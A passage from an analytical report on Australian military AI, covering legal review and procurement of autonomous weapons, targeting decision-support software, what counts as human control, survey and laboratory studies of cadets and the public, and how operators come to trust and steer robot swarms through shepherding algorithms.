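Liivoja concludes that any future agreement should spell out what predictability requires instead of just using the word. For the valley weapon, a rule might require the major to know, before launch, what kinds of object it will attack, where and for how long, and how often it made mistakes in similar conditions. Diplomats would find such a rule harder to agree on than the word "predictable", but a reviewer could apply it. Liivoja also notes that national policies on military AI largely avoid the term, so the Australian Army would find little guidance on it in other countries'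 policies.

### What the contract has to say

A lawyer can review only what the manufacturer discloses. If Defence buys a weapon without a right to the test results, or to notice of each update, the reviewer in the June example may never learn of the new classifier. Netta Goussac and Vincent Boulanin address procurement in their contribution to the special issue, *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence in Australia*. Defence has the most leverage during procurement, because a company hoping to win a contract will accept duties that it might refuse a year later.

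The most useful contract terms would require the supplier to hand over the test data, report every change to the model, keep old versions so that the Army could go back to one, and let Defence run its own trials. Someone in Defence also has to understand the results. *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, published by APLN, a network that works on nuclear and strategic risks in the Asia-Pacific, warns that without enough in-house technical skill, the ability to audit these systems "becomes aspirational rather than real".

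APLN nevertheless wants Defence to buy software faster, because the armed forces may be tempted to rely on prototypes when deliveries are late. Speed and scrutiny need not conflict if the contract provides for updates from the start and the level of scrutiny varies by product. The Strategist criticises Australia for applying the same acquisition rules to a device that jams a drone's radio link, whose effect is reversible, as to an autonomous weapon that kills. A jammer still needs some review because it can also cut off an ambulance's radio, but lawyers could reasonably spend most of their time on the weapon.

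Joint development with allies makes disclosure harder. Australia develops some AI with Britain and the United States under AUKUS, their defence partnership. The special issue's editors point out that the partners have different legal duties and standards of assurance, and that it may be unclear which of them is responsible. If an American company retrained the valley weapon's classifier for all three armies, Australia would still have to conduct its own Article 36 review, but the evidence might be held on a classified American server. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a technical remedy. Each country would register its systems, and software would record every country's restrictions on their use. This would show Australian officers that a version lacked approval, but it would not give them the test data.

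### Software that recommends targets

Many of the systems now influencing attacks are not weapons in the ordinary sense. A decision-support system might combine drone video, phone records and satellite pictures to suggest a house to bomb. The pilot, the aircraft and the bomb could all have passed their reviews years earlier.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes how 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used the American targeting software MSS to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 staff. In the US-Israeli war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used MSS to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. A staff of 20 has far fewer people who might notice a wrong address, although most of the 2,000 were probably not checking targets.

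Whether such software needs an Article 36 review depends on whether it is a "means or method of warfare". It arguably is, because it changes how an army selects what to attack. But maps and weather forecasts also affect targeting, so the category needs a limit. The Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* notes that lawyers have had similar arguments about cyber operations and about drugs or implants that enhance soldiers. It would make sense to require review only for software that proposes or ranks particular people or objects, because an error there can directly select the wrong target.

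Zena Assaad, one of the special issue's editors, and Adam Hepworth, an Army officer, write about decision-support systems in their article for the issue, *AI-DSS and the Erosion of Technical Integrity*. In Australian military engineering, technical integrity means roughly that equipment is safe and fit for service. An aircraft can stay certified while the software that guides its pilot gets steadily worse, for example because the enemy has changed its habits since the developers collected their data.

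Hepworth, who also writes with Hussein Abbass on how machines might represent a commander's intent, was an expert adviser to a global commission on military AI. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), the commission's report recommends building legal and ethical compliance into a system from its earliest development. The commission would extend this to the institutions around the system. Those institutions matter more for decision support than for a missile, because a recommendation can cause harm only when an organisation acts on it.

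Having a person formally make each decision may be less of a safeguard than it sounds. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns in *AI Decision Support Systems* that bad data or tampering can lead directly to a wrong target even while a human remains formally in control. The number of recommendations also limits how long a person can consider each one. An officer who works for ten hours has half an hour for each recommendation if she receives 20, but only three minutes if she receives 200, even though her authority is the same.

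In their introduction, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic call this a change in the "choice architecture" of war, meaning that the software affects which options people see, how the options look and how quickly someone has to choose. An Article 36 review of the software alone would miss some of this, because the same program could be safe with 20 recommendations a day and dangerous with 200. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, therefore calls for safeguards beyond formal review that cover how the software fits into target selection.

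The Strategist suggests thresholds at which a recommendation must go to human review before anyone acts on it. Since an officer already has to approve each recommendation, the extra review would help only if it were slower or done by someone with other sources of information. A second officer looking at the same screen would probably make the same mistake.

### Whether many stages amount to human control

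Australia uses the system of control to argue against a new treaty. States at the CCW have accepted part of the idea. One of their 2019 principles, reproduced by the campaign group Article 36 (2019), allows for human involvement "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon" but does not require it at any particular stage.

Critics object to that omission. In the valley, a minister, an engineer, a tester, a lawyer and the major could all do their jobs conscientiously. Each would have judged a kind of weapon, a kind of target or an hour of operations, but none would have judged the attack on these twenty men, who put down their rifles 40 minutes after the last human decision.

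Fighting in Ukraine has made the objection less hypothetical. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones used AI to identify targets in a field and killed at least two combatants. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The people who chose the field may have been right that only enemy soldiers were in it, but they could not have judged anyone who walked into it after the launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that the world needs rules that do not depend on individuals' intentions.

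Sanders' rifle is a poor answer to this objection, because a soldier with a rifle normally sees the person he shoots. Artillery is a better answer, because a gun crew may fire at a hill they cannot see, and a family may reach it before the shell does. Most people would still say that humans controlled the attack. But the shell lands within a minute or so at a place somebody chose, whereas the valley weapon has an hour to find targets nobody has seen.

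The disagreement partly depends on what counts as an "attack", because the duty to take precautions falls on whoever plans or decides on one. If the whole hour in the valley is a single attack, the major planned it and arguably exercised judgement. If each dive is a separate attack, nobody exercised judgement over any of them. The first reading becomes implausible as missions get longer, since it would let one decision cover a month of killing across a province.

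The number of stages is also a poor guide to how many faults will be caught. Nine independent checks that each caught half of all faults would together miss only about one fault in 500. If all nine relied on the same flawed surrender trials, they would miss half. The stages in a weapon's life are closer to the second case, because the lawyer reads the tester's report, the trainer teaches from the lawyer's conditions and the major trusts them all. Sanders makes a related point about accountability, that unless responsibilities are clearly assigned, everyone may assume legal compliance is someone else's problem.

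The special issue also includes Ingvild Bode and Anna Nadibaidze's *Pathways Towards Ensuring Human Control and Judgement Across the Military AI Lifecycle*. Control and judgement are different things. An engineer who limits a weapon to one valley controls it, even years later, but only someone with current information can judge whether an attack there is justified today. The Cove reports that American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves open how recent or specific the judgement has to be.

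Earlier stages can make up for some of this by leaving less to judge later. For example, a weapon might be able to attack only aircraft on a military runway, for ten minutes, while a drone watches for civilians and an operator can call it off. The commander who launches it knows nearly everything she needs to know about each strike. She understands and influences the use of force enough to answer for it, so she seems to have meaningful human control even though she never approves a particular target. The same argument fails for the valley, where the weapon could operate for an hour over a large area and its targets were people whose status could change in seconds.

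Other bodies have put more weight on the moment of use. A 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, focuses on that stage in discussing when people should exercise control. The 2019 working paper on unpredictability goes further and treats supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off as an absolute minimum for countering the risks. It adds that even this is "no panacea", since people need enough time to intervene meaningfully.

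Australia could adopt such a minimum without giving up its nine stages. The legal review of every weapon could state who will make the last human judgement before an attack, what that person will know, and how old the judgement may be when the weapon strikes. For the runway, the limit might be ten minutes. For a Ghost Shark that has been out of contact for two weeks, it would be two weeks, and the lawyers would have to explain why that was acceptable.

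## What officer cadets, the public and operators say and do

A legal review can specify which officer makes the last judgement before an attack, but the outcome also depends on how that officer treats the machine. Researchers at UNSW Canberra have studied what people want from military machines and how they behave around them. They surveyed officer cadets about serving beside robots, had members of the public design military systems within a budget, and tested whether AI labels on a screen changed cadets' decisions to shoot.

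### The 2019 survey of officer cadets

In early 2019 the values group led by Jai Galliott surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at ADFA about autonomous weapons. Nearly all were aged 18 to 24, about a quarter were women, and 45% were in the Army. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) wrote that they believed it was the largest survey of serving personnel on the subject.

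The cadets said how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". The robot came in four versions, each more independent than the one before.

| What the robot does | Cadets unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
|---|---:|
| A human operator controls every function | 3% |
| A human controls it, but it performs some preprogrammed functions alone | 6% |
| It makes preprogrammed decisions about using force in set areas | About 32% |
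| It can use force independently | About 47% |

The third figure is the remainder after subtracting the willing and the uncertain, and the fourth is an average of the three services, weighted by size. The largest jump comes when the robot makes any decisions about force, even within limits people have set. Australia's system of control relies on such limits, so many future officers may be uneasy about weapons the system would approve.

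Among the cadets, 42% in the Navy, 48% in the Army and 50% in the Air Force were reluctant to deploy beside the most independent robot. Galliott and Wyatt write that a "significant majority" would refuse, but there is a majority only if the uncertain cadets count as refusing. Willingness did fall, and campaigners cite this in SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

The cadets also rated the importance of ten possible benefits and thirteen possible risks. Among the risks, 86% rated the accuracy of targeting as important, 83% safety and 76% loss of human control. Only 59% rated accountability, the subject of Sparrow's argument, as important. Among the benefits, between 83% and 89% rated reducing harm to Australian personnel, allies and civilians as important. Lower costs, which defence planners often mention, were important to 27%.

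Fewer than 12% of the cadets thought it important to reduce harm to enemy combatants. Galliott and Wyatt call this a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. The result is worrying if the cadets were thinking of men like the twenty in the valley who had put down their rifles. But they may have pictured an enemy who was still shooting at them, whom the law allows them to kill.

These ratings are weaker evidence of the cadets' reasons than they look. The researchers wrote the lists, and a cadet could rate every risk as important and still be willing to deploy. The researchers report no test of whether cadets who worried about accuracy were less willing to deploy.

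In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, a chapter in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka analyse what appears to be the same survey. They conclude that cadets are open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions", which sounds more positive than Galliott and Wyatt's conclusion but is compatible with it. Nearly all the cadets accepted a robot that a person controls, and about half baulked at one that attacks by itself. The chapter also covers whether cadets would rather oversee a robot or carry out a mission themselves, and warns that relying on machines could erode soldiers' moral skills.

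Some of the right conditions may be practical. In a later article, Galliott and Wyatt consider design features such as ways to confirm that the robot has understood a command and to see how confident it is in the decisions behind its actions.

Inexperience doesn't seem to fully explain the cadets' caution. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a survey of senior officers at two American war colleges, who could also be sceptical of operating alongside AI.

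### Designing a submarine on a budget

Galliott's group promoted value-sensitive design, and Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken has developed it furthest for Australian military systems. In this method, a value is anything a person or group considers important in life, and designers look for the values of everyone a technology will affect, not only its users.

Boshuijzen-van Burken used electric cars to explain the idea to UNSW Canberra. A silent car suits its driver but is dangerous for a blind pedestrian, and some countries now require electric cars to make a noise. Designers could have added the noise from the start if they had consulted pedestrians. In a primer on autonomous weapons, she argues that the method should also cover the institutions around a military technology, because armed forces use the technology on behalf of society.

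People value many things that compete for money. Most will say that both human control and reliability matter if a survey simply asks. Economists call the resulting exaggeration hypothetical bias. Participatory value evaluation is meant to reduce this bias. Participants see a decision-maker's options and what each would do, choose among them within a fixed budget, and explain their choices in writing. The Dutch government had used the method on questions such as COVID-19 policy.

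Boshuijzen-van Burken and researchers from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and the Dutch firm Populytics were the first to apply participatory value evaluation to weapons. They began with an online meeting of engineers, lawyers, ethicists and non-governmental organisations, who suggested two machines and the features that might matter. *Value Sensitive Design meets Participatory Value Evaluation for autonomous systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues, 2023) reports that this group was generally concerned about the environment and about geopolitical and economic stability.

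Between March and May 2023, 1,980 Australians from an online panel completed the design tasks. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender and education. The TAS centre funded the work, and Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues published the results in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (2024).

One task was to improve a submarine that clears mines. In its basic form it detonates a mine without asking anyone if it is 99% sure that it has found one. Participants could move four sliders, each with four positions:

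- *human control*, by having a person make more of the decisions
- *sensitivity*, by adding sonar sensors
- *reliability*, by adding batteries
- *self-sustainability*, by buying more parts from Australia and its allies

The budget covered roughly a quarter of what was on offer. A participant might buy extra batteries so the submarine can stay out for days, then more sonar, then a person to approve every detonation. The cost meter would then turn red, and she couldn't submit her design until she gave something up.

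Participants increased human control less often than any of the other values.

| Setting for human control | Participants |
|---|---:|
| None: the submarine is fully autonomous | 31% |
| It needs permission when it is less than 99% certain | 61% |
| It always needs permission | 6% |
| It always needs permission, and a person monitors it every hour | 1% |

Ninety-two percent of participants let the submarine detonate a mine on its own when it was nearly certain. Two-thirds of that group also paid for a person to decide the doubtful cases, which is a reasonable use of people's limited time. Many participants also thought the stakes were low, and one wrote that a wrong decision deep underwater was "not that big of an issue".

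A statistical analysis found four groups of participants with similar designs. The largest group, 69% of participants, spread the money fairly evenly. Another 15% spent heavily on reliability and almost nothing on human control, while 8% put human control well ahead of everything else. The remaining 9% didn't move any sliders, perhaps because they had technical trouble or weren't taking the task seriously.

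The other machine was a drone that drops bombs and hits its intended target 98% of the time. Participants chose from seven extras, again on a budget. Video recording of the bombings was the most popular, at 40%, followed by an emergency communication system at 39%, spare battery power at 32% and human-assisted decision-making at 28%. Of those who had left the submarine fully autonomous, 23% chose human help for the drone. One participant wanted to be sure that the target wasn't "a party boat or something".

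Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that a debate focused on human control may overlook other things the public cares about, such as whether the machine is reliable, whether anyone can verify what it did, and whether it comes back. Their evidence is good, particularly the reasons participants wrote down. For example, the researchers offered video recording mainly as a means of accountability, but many participants wanted it to settle disputes about what had happened or to improve the drone.

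The ranking is less informative because it depends on the options offered and their prices. Some people chose emergency communications because they remembered losing their phone signal in a bushfire, which has little to do with how a drone should carry out a bombing. If a human decision-maker had cost half as much, more participants might have bought one. The two tasks also used different formats and options, so the researchers rightly avoid drawing strong conclusions from the numerical differences between them.

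Before the design tasks, participants answered a direct question about autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target. In response, 54% of participants supported them, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues count 33% as opposed. That 33% consists of 25% of the whole sample who would drop their objection if the machines were better than humans at the job, and 8% who objected regardless.

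The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots got a very different result in 2019, when 59% of its 1,000 Australian respondents opposed autonomous weapons, according to Galliott and Wyatt. The war in Ukraine began between the two surveys, but the wording of the questions probably matters too. Galliott and Wyatt describe an American study in which opposition fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons were described as protecting American soldiers and working better than remote-controlled ones, so a single percentage is weak evidence for either side of the debate.

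Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommended repeating their study in countries that work with Australia's armed forces, because many answers reflected Australia's remoteness. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a later cross-national survey experiment by other researchers, examines whether public opposition to these weapons is a deep moral conviction or varies with circumstances such as the risk of misidentifying a target.

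Discussion can also change people's answers. In *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, experts from armed forces, foreign policy, industry and non-governmental organisations changed their views of which options were acceptable after discussing the values involved. So an answer that someone gives once, alone at a computer, by moving a slider may be a first thought rather than a settled view.

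### Whether labels on a screen change who gets shot

MERLIN, the military ethics laboratory at UNSW Canberra, has studied behaviour more directly. Its experiments concern "vision AI", software that draws boxes around objects in a video and labels them. The worry is that users will show automation bias, either by following a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it (a commission error) or by failing to act because the software gave no prompt (an omission error).

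The researchers ran a pilot in 2023 with Athena AI, targeting software that flags protected people and objects. An operator watched role players through the camera of a disabled remote weapon and decided whether to press the firing button (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues 2023, *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield*). The paper also notes that painting a rifle an unusual colour can sometimes defeat the software. The pilot suggested that the software's labels had some influence. But participants did the task without AI on one day and with it on the next (McLaughlin 2023, *Gunning for an edge*), so practice could also explain the difference.

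The main experiments, in August and September 2024, separated these effects. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recruited 81 cadets to each play a gunner covering teammates from 500 metres away. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and clicked a mouse to shoot.

In half the clips, someone in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the others, a man or a woman walked past carrying a gun or a phone. Labels imitating Athena AI's were right, wrong or absent. The correct decision was to shoot anyone with a weapon and no one else.

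The first 54 cadets saw clear video, and the labels made no difference. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets.

| Correct decisions | Clear video | Blurred video |
|---|---:|---:|
| All clips | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| With a correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| With no label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| With a wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

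The published paper describes the three lower rows as covering the cabin clips alone, but they average out to the overall figures, so they almost certainly cover both sets. Labels had no statistically significant effect in any of the paper's four models. In the blurred clips, cadets did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, probably by chance.

The camera mattered far more. The modelled probability that a cadet would shoot a person in military clothes who was holding a camera, when the label on the screen was wrong, was 68% in clear video and 80% in blurred video. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40* tentatively suggests that cadets confused the camera's long lens with the rifle in other clips. Before these experiments, Boshuijzen-van Burken had told McLaughlin that soldiers might have to deal with software that mistakes a camera with a big lens for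 a gun.

The paper nevertheless says that cadets hesitated to shoot. It reports that in clear video they were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 69% of the time when they should have fired. The 96% figure is impossible if most of them shot the person with the camera. The numbers do fit if 96% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right and 69% of their decisions to shoot were. On this reading, the cadets were too ready to shoot, since 31% of their shots in clear video and 37% in blurred video were at unarmed people.

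### Why the labels had no clear effect

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, argue that optimists and pessimists about military AI both wrongly assume that people will pay attention to it. They suggest that under-reliance may be a problem as well as over-reliance. People are used to trusting their own eyes, and the researchers had warned these cadets that the labels might be wrong.

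A simpler explanation is that wrong labels were as common as right ones in the full set of clips, so a label gave no useful information about what the person was holding. Suppose a cadet is 70% sure that she sees a rifle and the label reads "camera". If the software is right half the time, she should still be 70% sure. If it is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, she should be only about 11% sure and hold her fire. Many cadets said that they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, which was sensible with this software but would be harmful with a good system.

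The experiments are therefore a weak test of automation bias, which is most dangerous when a machine is usually right and people get out of the habit of checking it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use labels that are right about 80% of the time. They also want more time pressure and more ambiguous behaviour, since some cadets found the clips slow and the enemy obvious.

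The small sample is another reason for caution, with only about 54 decisions for each kind of label in the blurred cabin clips. The modelled chance of correctly shooting a person in military clothes with a rifle was 87% with a wrong label and about 70% with no label. That difference was not statistically significant and is in an odd direction, but it would matter a lot if it were real. The results are stronger evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

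The cadets' accounts of the labels' influence also differed from their behaviour. In the clear round, about half said that correct labels had not affected their decisions. In the blurred round, far fewer said this, and 45% said that wrong labels had affected them negatively. Yet the models showed no reliable effect in either round. The cadets were also overwhelmingly confident in their wrong decisions, and more confident overall when the video was blurred.

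The cadets relied on their own judgement and shot most of the people carrying cameras. Accurate labels might have stopped them, had they trusted the labels. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues take the cadets' self-reliance as a reason to keep a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, but the results are poor support for that. The case for human control has to rest on something else, such as people's ability to answer for what they decide.

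In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) advise designers to present trade-offs openly and rely on human reflection. They caution against assuming that isolated prompts will change people's moral priorities for long.

### Acceptance, trustworthiness and conduct under fire

Public acceptance is poor evidence that a machine is trustworthy. The researchers told the people who designed the submarine that it was right 99% of the time, and those people had no way to check. Many made their approval depend on that figure. One was content with autonomy "as long as the device is reliable and sensitive". Such approval is conditional, and only testing can establish whether the machine meets the condition.

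The researchers mostly recognise that public preferences don't prove a design is safe. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, for example, offer them as guidance for designers, and UNSW lists social acceptance and moral acceptability as separate aims of value-sensitive design. Although the public has no particular knowledge of whether a classifier works, it has a special claim to be heard on what its armed forces should build and which risks are worth taking.

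Galliott and Wyatt treat cadets' reluctance partly as a training problem. They want the academy to get cadets used to autonomous systems and dispel "remaining myths" about them. This would be useful if the exercises used real machines and let cadets see them fail. But the cadets' main concerns were accuracy and safety, which are good reasons to be wary of an untested weapon, and training cadets would not make the weapon more accurate.

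Cadets' answers may not predict what they will do. Galliott and Wyatt think attitudes will matter in combat, because a platoon whose lieutenant distrusts a robot may leave it behind. That is plausible, but an officer may have orders to use the robot, and one who was reluctant in a classroom may change her mind when the alternative is risking a soldier's life. Galliott and Wyatt recommended interviewing a sample of the same cadets and surveying experienced sergeants, who would advise the cadets once they are officers in the field.

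MERLIN's researchers are more sceptical of what people say, because soldiers sometimes do what they know to be wrong. In 2011 a British marine, Alexander Blackman, shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner and then told his comrades that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. In 2020 an Australian inquiry reported credible evidence that 25 Australian personnel were involved in the unlawful killing of 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan. A questionnaire about the rules would probably not have identified the people who later broke them.

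Watching people choose is better than asking them what they would choose, but clicking a mouse in a quiet laboratory is very different from combat. Only 4 of the 81 cadets had any combat experience, and 10 had operated a remote weapon. Nobody was tired or in danger, and shooting the wrong person had no consequences. Dobos and colleagues caution against concluding from their results that AI labels will have no effect on a real battlefield.

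## Trust between people and robot swarms

The officer cadets in MERLIN's experiments could judge the AI's labels by comparing them with the video, and many stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. But someone supervising a swarm may not be able to tell when it has made a mistake. If 27 drones are crossing a hillside and one drops behind, it might be broken, avoiding a tree or doing what its rules require.

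Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at UNSW Canberra, studies how people could steer robot swarms and know when to rely on them. Researchers in this field, called trusted autonomy, treat trust largely as an engineering problem.

### What the researchers mean by trust

Abbass edited the book *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (2018) with Jason Scholz, who also helped propose MinAI, and Darryn Reid, a DSTG scientist. In 2016, Abbass and colleagues had described trusted autonomy as the study and design of interactions between two entities that each have some autonomy. Either can be a person or a machine, so the machine may also have to assess how far to rely on the person, as the imagined command system did when it took tasks away from an overloaded operator.

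Much of this research draws on a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See. They treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help you reach your goals when the situation is uncertain and you could suffer if it doesn't. Trust can be too high or too low. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, describes the aim as "calibrated trust", which is neither.

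Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. Instead, they ask people to rate their trust, count how often people accept the machine's suggestions, and time how long people take to respond. The most informative measure is probably the rate of correct rejections, or how often people reject a suggestion that is wrong.

Some researchers want the machine to use such measurements during a mission. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) reviews what a system would have to monitor to adapt to its operator. One difficulty is that a swarm makes decisions far faster than a person does. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Aya Hussein and Abbass, 2018) considers letting both the operator and the software influence how much autonomy the swarm has at any moment. This could spare a busy operator a lot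 of work, but it could also take control away from someone with good reasons to be cautious.

Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, tried to predict operators' trust from their behaviour. They modelled trust as changing from moment to moment depending on what the swarm is doing, and used a learning algorithm to fit the model to operators' demonstrations. Compared with an existing model, theirs reduced prediction errors by up to 39.6% when a person steered the swarm, 36.5% when control was shared and 28.8% when the swarm was autonomous, the case where an accurate estimate of trust would be most useful.

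A designer could use such a model to warn operators who trust the swarm too much, or to find out which displays increase operators' trust in it.

### Why a swarm is harder to trust than one robot

A swarm can be much more or much less reliable than its individual members. Suppose each of 27 drones has a 99% chance of getting through a mission without breaking down, and the breakdowns are unrelated. The chance that all 27 get through is 0.99^27, or about 76%. If the mission needs every drone, it will fail about one time in four. If it can spare three drones, it will fail less than once in 5,000 missions.

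An operator who knows only that each drone is 99% reliable therefore knows very little about the swarm. The calculation is also wrong if one cause can affect many drones at once. All 27 may run the same software and depend on the same satellite signals, so an enemy who confuses one may confuse them all.

People also find it hard to see how well a swarm is performing. *Meaningful Human Command* reports that a robot's performance is the main influence on whether people trust it. But when Nam and colleagues had people supervise swarms searching for targets, the participants judged the swarms more by their physical characteristics than by their performance, which was unclear to them. A swarm that keeps a neat formation can therefore look competent even if it is searching the wrong area.

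Another reason is that the group may behave in ways its instructions don't describe. Each drone follows a few rules about its neighbours, and a pattern emerges from thousands of small adjustments. An engineer can explain every rule correctly and still be surprised by the pattern. Shepherding, the control method that Abbass's group has studied most, shows how this happens with very simple rules.

### How one shepherd steers a flock

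A sheepdog can move a flock of 80 without directing any sheep individually, because sheep move away from the dog and towards each other. In a robot version, one control vehicle steers many simpler ones that are programmed to keep away from it. The operator needs to command only the control vehicle, and the others do not need to be given a destination.

Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014), in *Solving the shepherding problem*, built the model that much of this work starts from. A simulated sheep mostly stands still until the shepherd comes within 65 metres. It then heads in a direction that combines several influences, with these relative strengths:

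- 2 for moving away from any sheep closer than 2 metres
- 1.05 for moving towards the centre of its nearest neighbours
- 1 for moving away from the shepherd
- 0.5 for continuing in its previous direction
- 0.3 for random error

The shepherd moves 1.5 times as fast as the sheep and chooses between two actions. If any sheep has strayed too far from the centre of the flock, the shepherd "collects" by heading for a point just behind the sheep furthest out. Otherwise it "drives" by heading for a point behind the flock, on the far side from the destination. It stops whenever it comes within 6 metres of a sheep, because a dog that gets too close tends to split the flock.

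The limit on straying depends on the number of sheep, *N*, and on the distance *r* at which sheep start to push apart:

*f*(*N*) = *r* × *N*^(2/3)

With *r* = 2 metres and 27 sheep, the limit is 2 × 27^(2/3) = 18 metres. If 26 sheep are within 12 metres of the centre and the last is 20 metres away, the shepherd goes to collect the last one. Once that sheep is back within 18 metres, the shepherd heads for a driving position about 10 metres behind the flock.

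The power of two-thirds gives the flock some room to spread out. If each sheep needed a fixed amount of ground, the flock would fill a circle whose radius grows with the square root of the number of sheep, which would give a limit of 2 × √27, or about 10.4 metres. Only a perfectly circular flock would fit inside that limit, so with an oval flock the shepherd would keep going back for sheep that were not really lost.

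Strömbom and colleagues compared the model with a working Kelpie that herded 46 merino sheep in South Australia in 2010, with GPS loggers on all the animals. The dog and the simulated shepherd both spent the most time about 10 metres from the centre of the flock, and they split their time between collecting and driving in similar proportions. This is encouraging, but the comparison used only one dog and three trials, the researchers had adjusted the model's settings to resemble the real animals, and other rules might fit equally well.

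The simulated shepherd also weaves from side to side behind the flock, as real dogs do. Earlier models included an explicit instruction to weave. In this one, the shepherd weaves because it repeatedly leaves its driving position to collect sheep that drift off the edges. Someone who had read the rule without seeing it run would probably not expect the weaving.

### Where the rule fails

The rule works well only if each sheep responds to enough of the others. Strömbom and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each combination of flock size (up to 150 sheep) and number of neighbours each sheep responded to. The shepherd always succeeded when each sheep was drawn towards at least 53% of the flock. When sheep responded to only a few neighbours, the flock tended to split and the shepherd rarely succeeded.

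This is a serious limitation for robots, because a drone in a large swarm may be able to sense only the few drones nearest to it. The researchers tried a shepherd that brings in one subgroup at a time. With 201 sheep that each responded to 20 neighbours, it brought in the whole flock in 56 of 100 runs. When it failed, it had typically got stuck between two or more groups, but it had usually brought in most of the sheep by then.

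Later versions of the shepherding method do better. In *JSwarm* (2022), by Abbass and colleagues, the dog takes a curved path to avoid scattering sheep on the way. Hepworth, Hussein and colleagues (2024) dealt with swarms whose members react differently to the shepherd. Their shepherd measures how the swarm moves, identifies its type, and chooses suitable behaviour from a library. The method succeeded with both uniform and mixed swarms, but the operator also has to worry that the shepherd might identify the wrong type.

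All these methods also work only if the swarm avoids the shepherd. Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud (2026), in *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem*, point out that in practice it may not, just as a group may not follow a leader. In their title, they recommend leading when possible and herding when necessary. Engineers can program friendly drones to keep away from a shepherd, but not an enemy's drones or a frightened crowd.

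UNSW advertises a shepherding technology for commanders that it says can "scale arbitrarily to any size" in a verifiable and trustworthy way. The technology may well use better rules than the 2014 model, but a buyer would need to know how often it succeeds at each size and how many neighbours each vehicle has to sense. In the simulations, size and the number of neighbours made the difference between certain success and near-certain failure. Abbass and Hunjet (2021) are more cautious in the opening chapter of their book on shepherding uncrewed vehicles, writing that AI still has a long way to go even with this "seemingly modest goal".

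### The transparency architecture

Under the 2014 shepherding rule, the shepherd does not start driving the swarm while any member is too far from its centre. For a swarm of 27 drones, the limit is 18 metres. If one drone lands with a dead motor 25 metres from the centre, the shepherd keeps trying to collect it even though it doesn't move, which can hold up the other 26. The operator's map shows only that the shepherd is active and the swarm is not advancing.

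Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, set out what an operator needs when working with a swarm. Abbass is a co-author, and the US Navy's research office funded the work. Hepworth and colleagues criticise researchers for using "transparency" loosely and often confusing it with related terms. In their scheme, transparency is the overall aim, and interpretability, explainability and predictability are its parts.

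Roughly, interpretability means putting the machine's signals into terms that the operator understands. Explainability means giving reasons for what the machine does, and predictability means letting the operator anticipate what it will do next. This is how a display might provide each of them for the stalled swarm:

| Part | What the operator wants to know | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
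| Interpretability | What does this status code mean? | The shepherd is collecting drone 14 |
| Explainability | Why is it doing that? | Drone 14 is 25 m from the centre, and the limit is 18 m |
| Predictability | What will happen next? | The swarm will stay here until drone 14 moves or somebody releases it |

A message can include one of these parts without the others. The status message is clear but doesn't show that the shepherd will go on forever. The reason is also correct, but an operator who didn't know that the motor was dead might reasonably expect the problem to clear up in a minute. The operator can learn only from the prediction that they need to act. The prediction is also the hardest of the three to provide, because the software has to work out how the whole swarm will behave, not just report its own state.

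The weaving shepherd has the opposite problem, because an operator who watched it for ten minutes could predict the weaving fairly well without any idea what causes it. Being able to predict it may be enough until something unusual happens, such as half the swarm losing sight of the other half.

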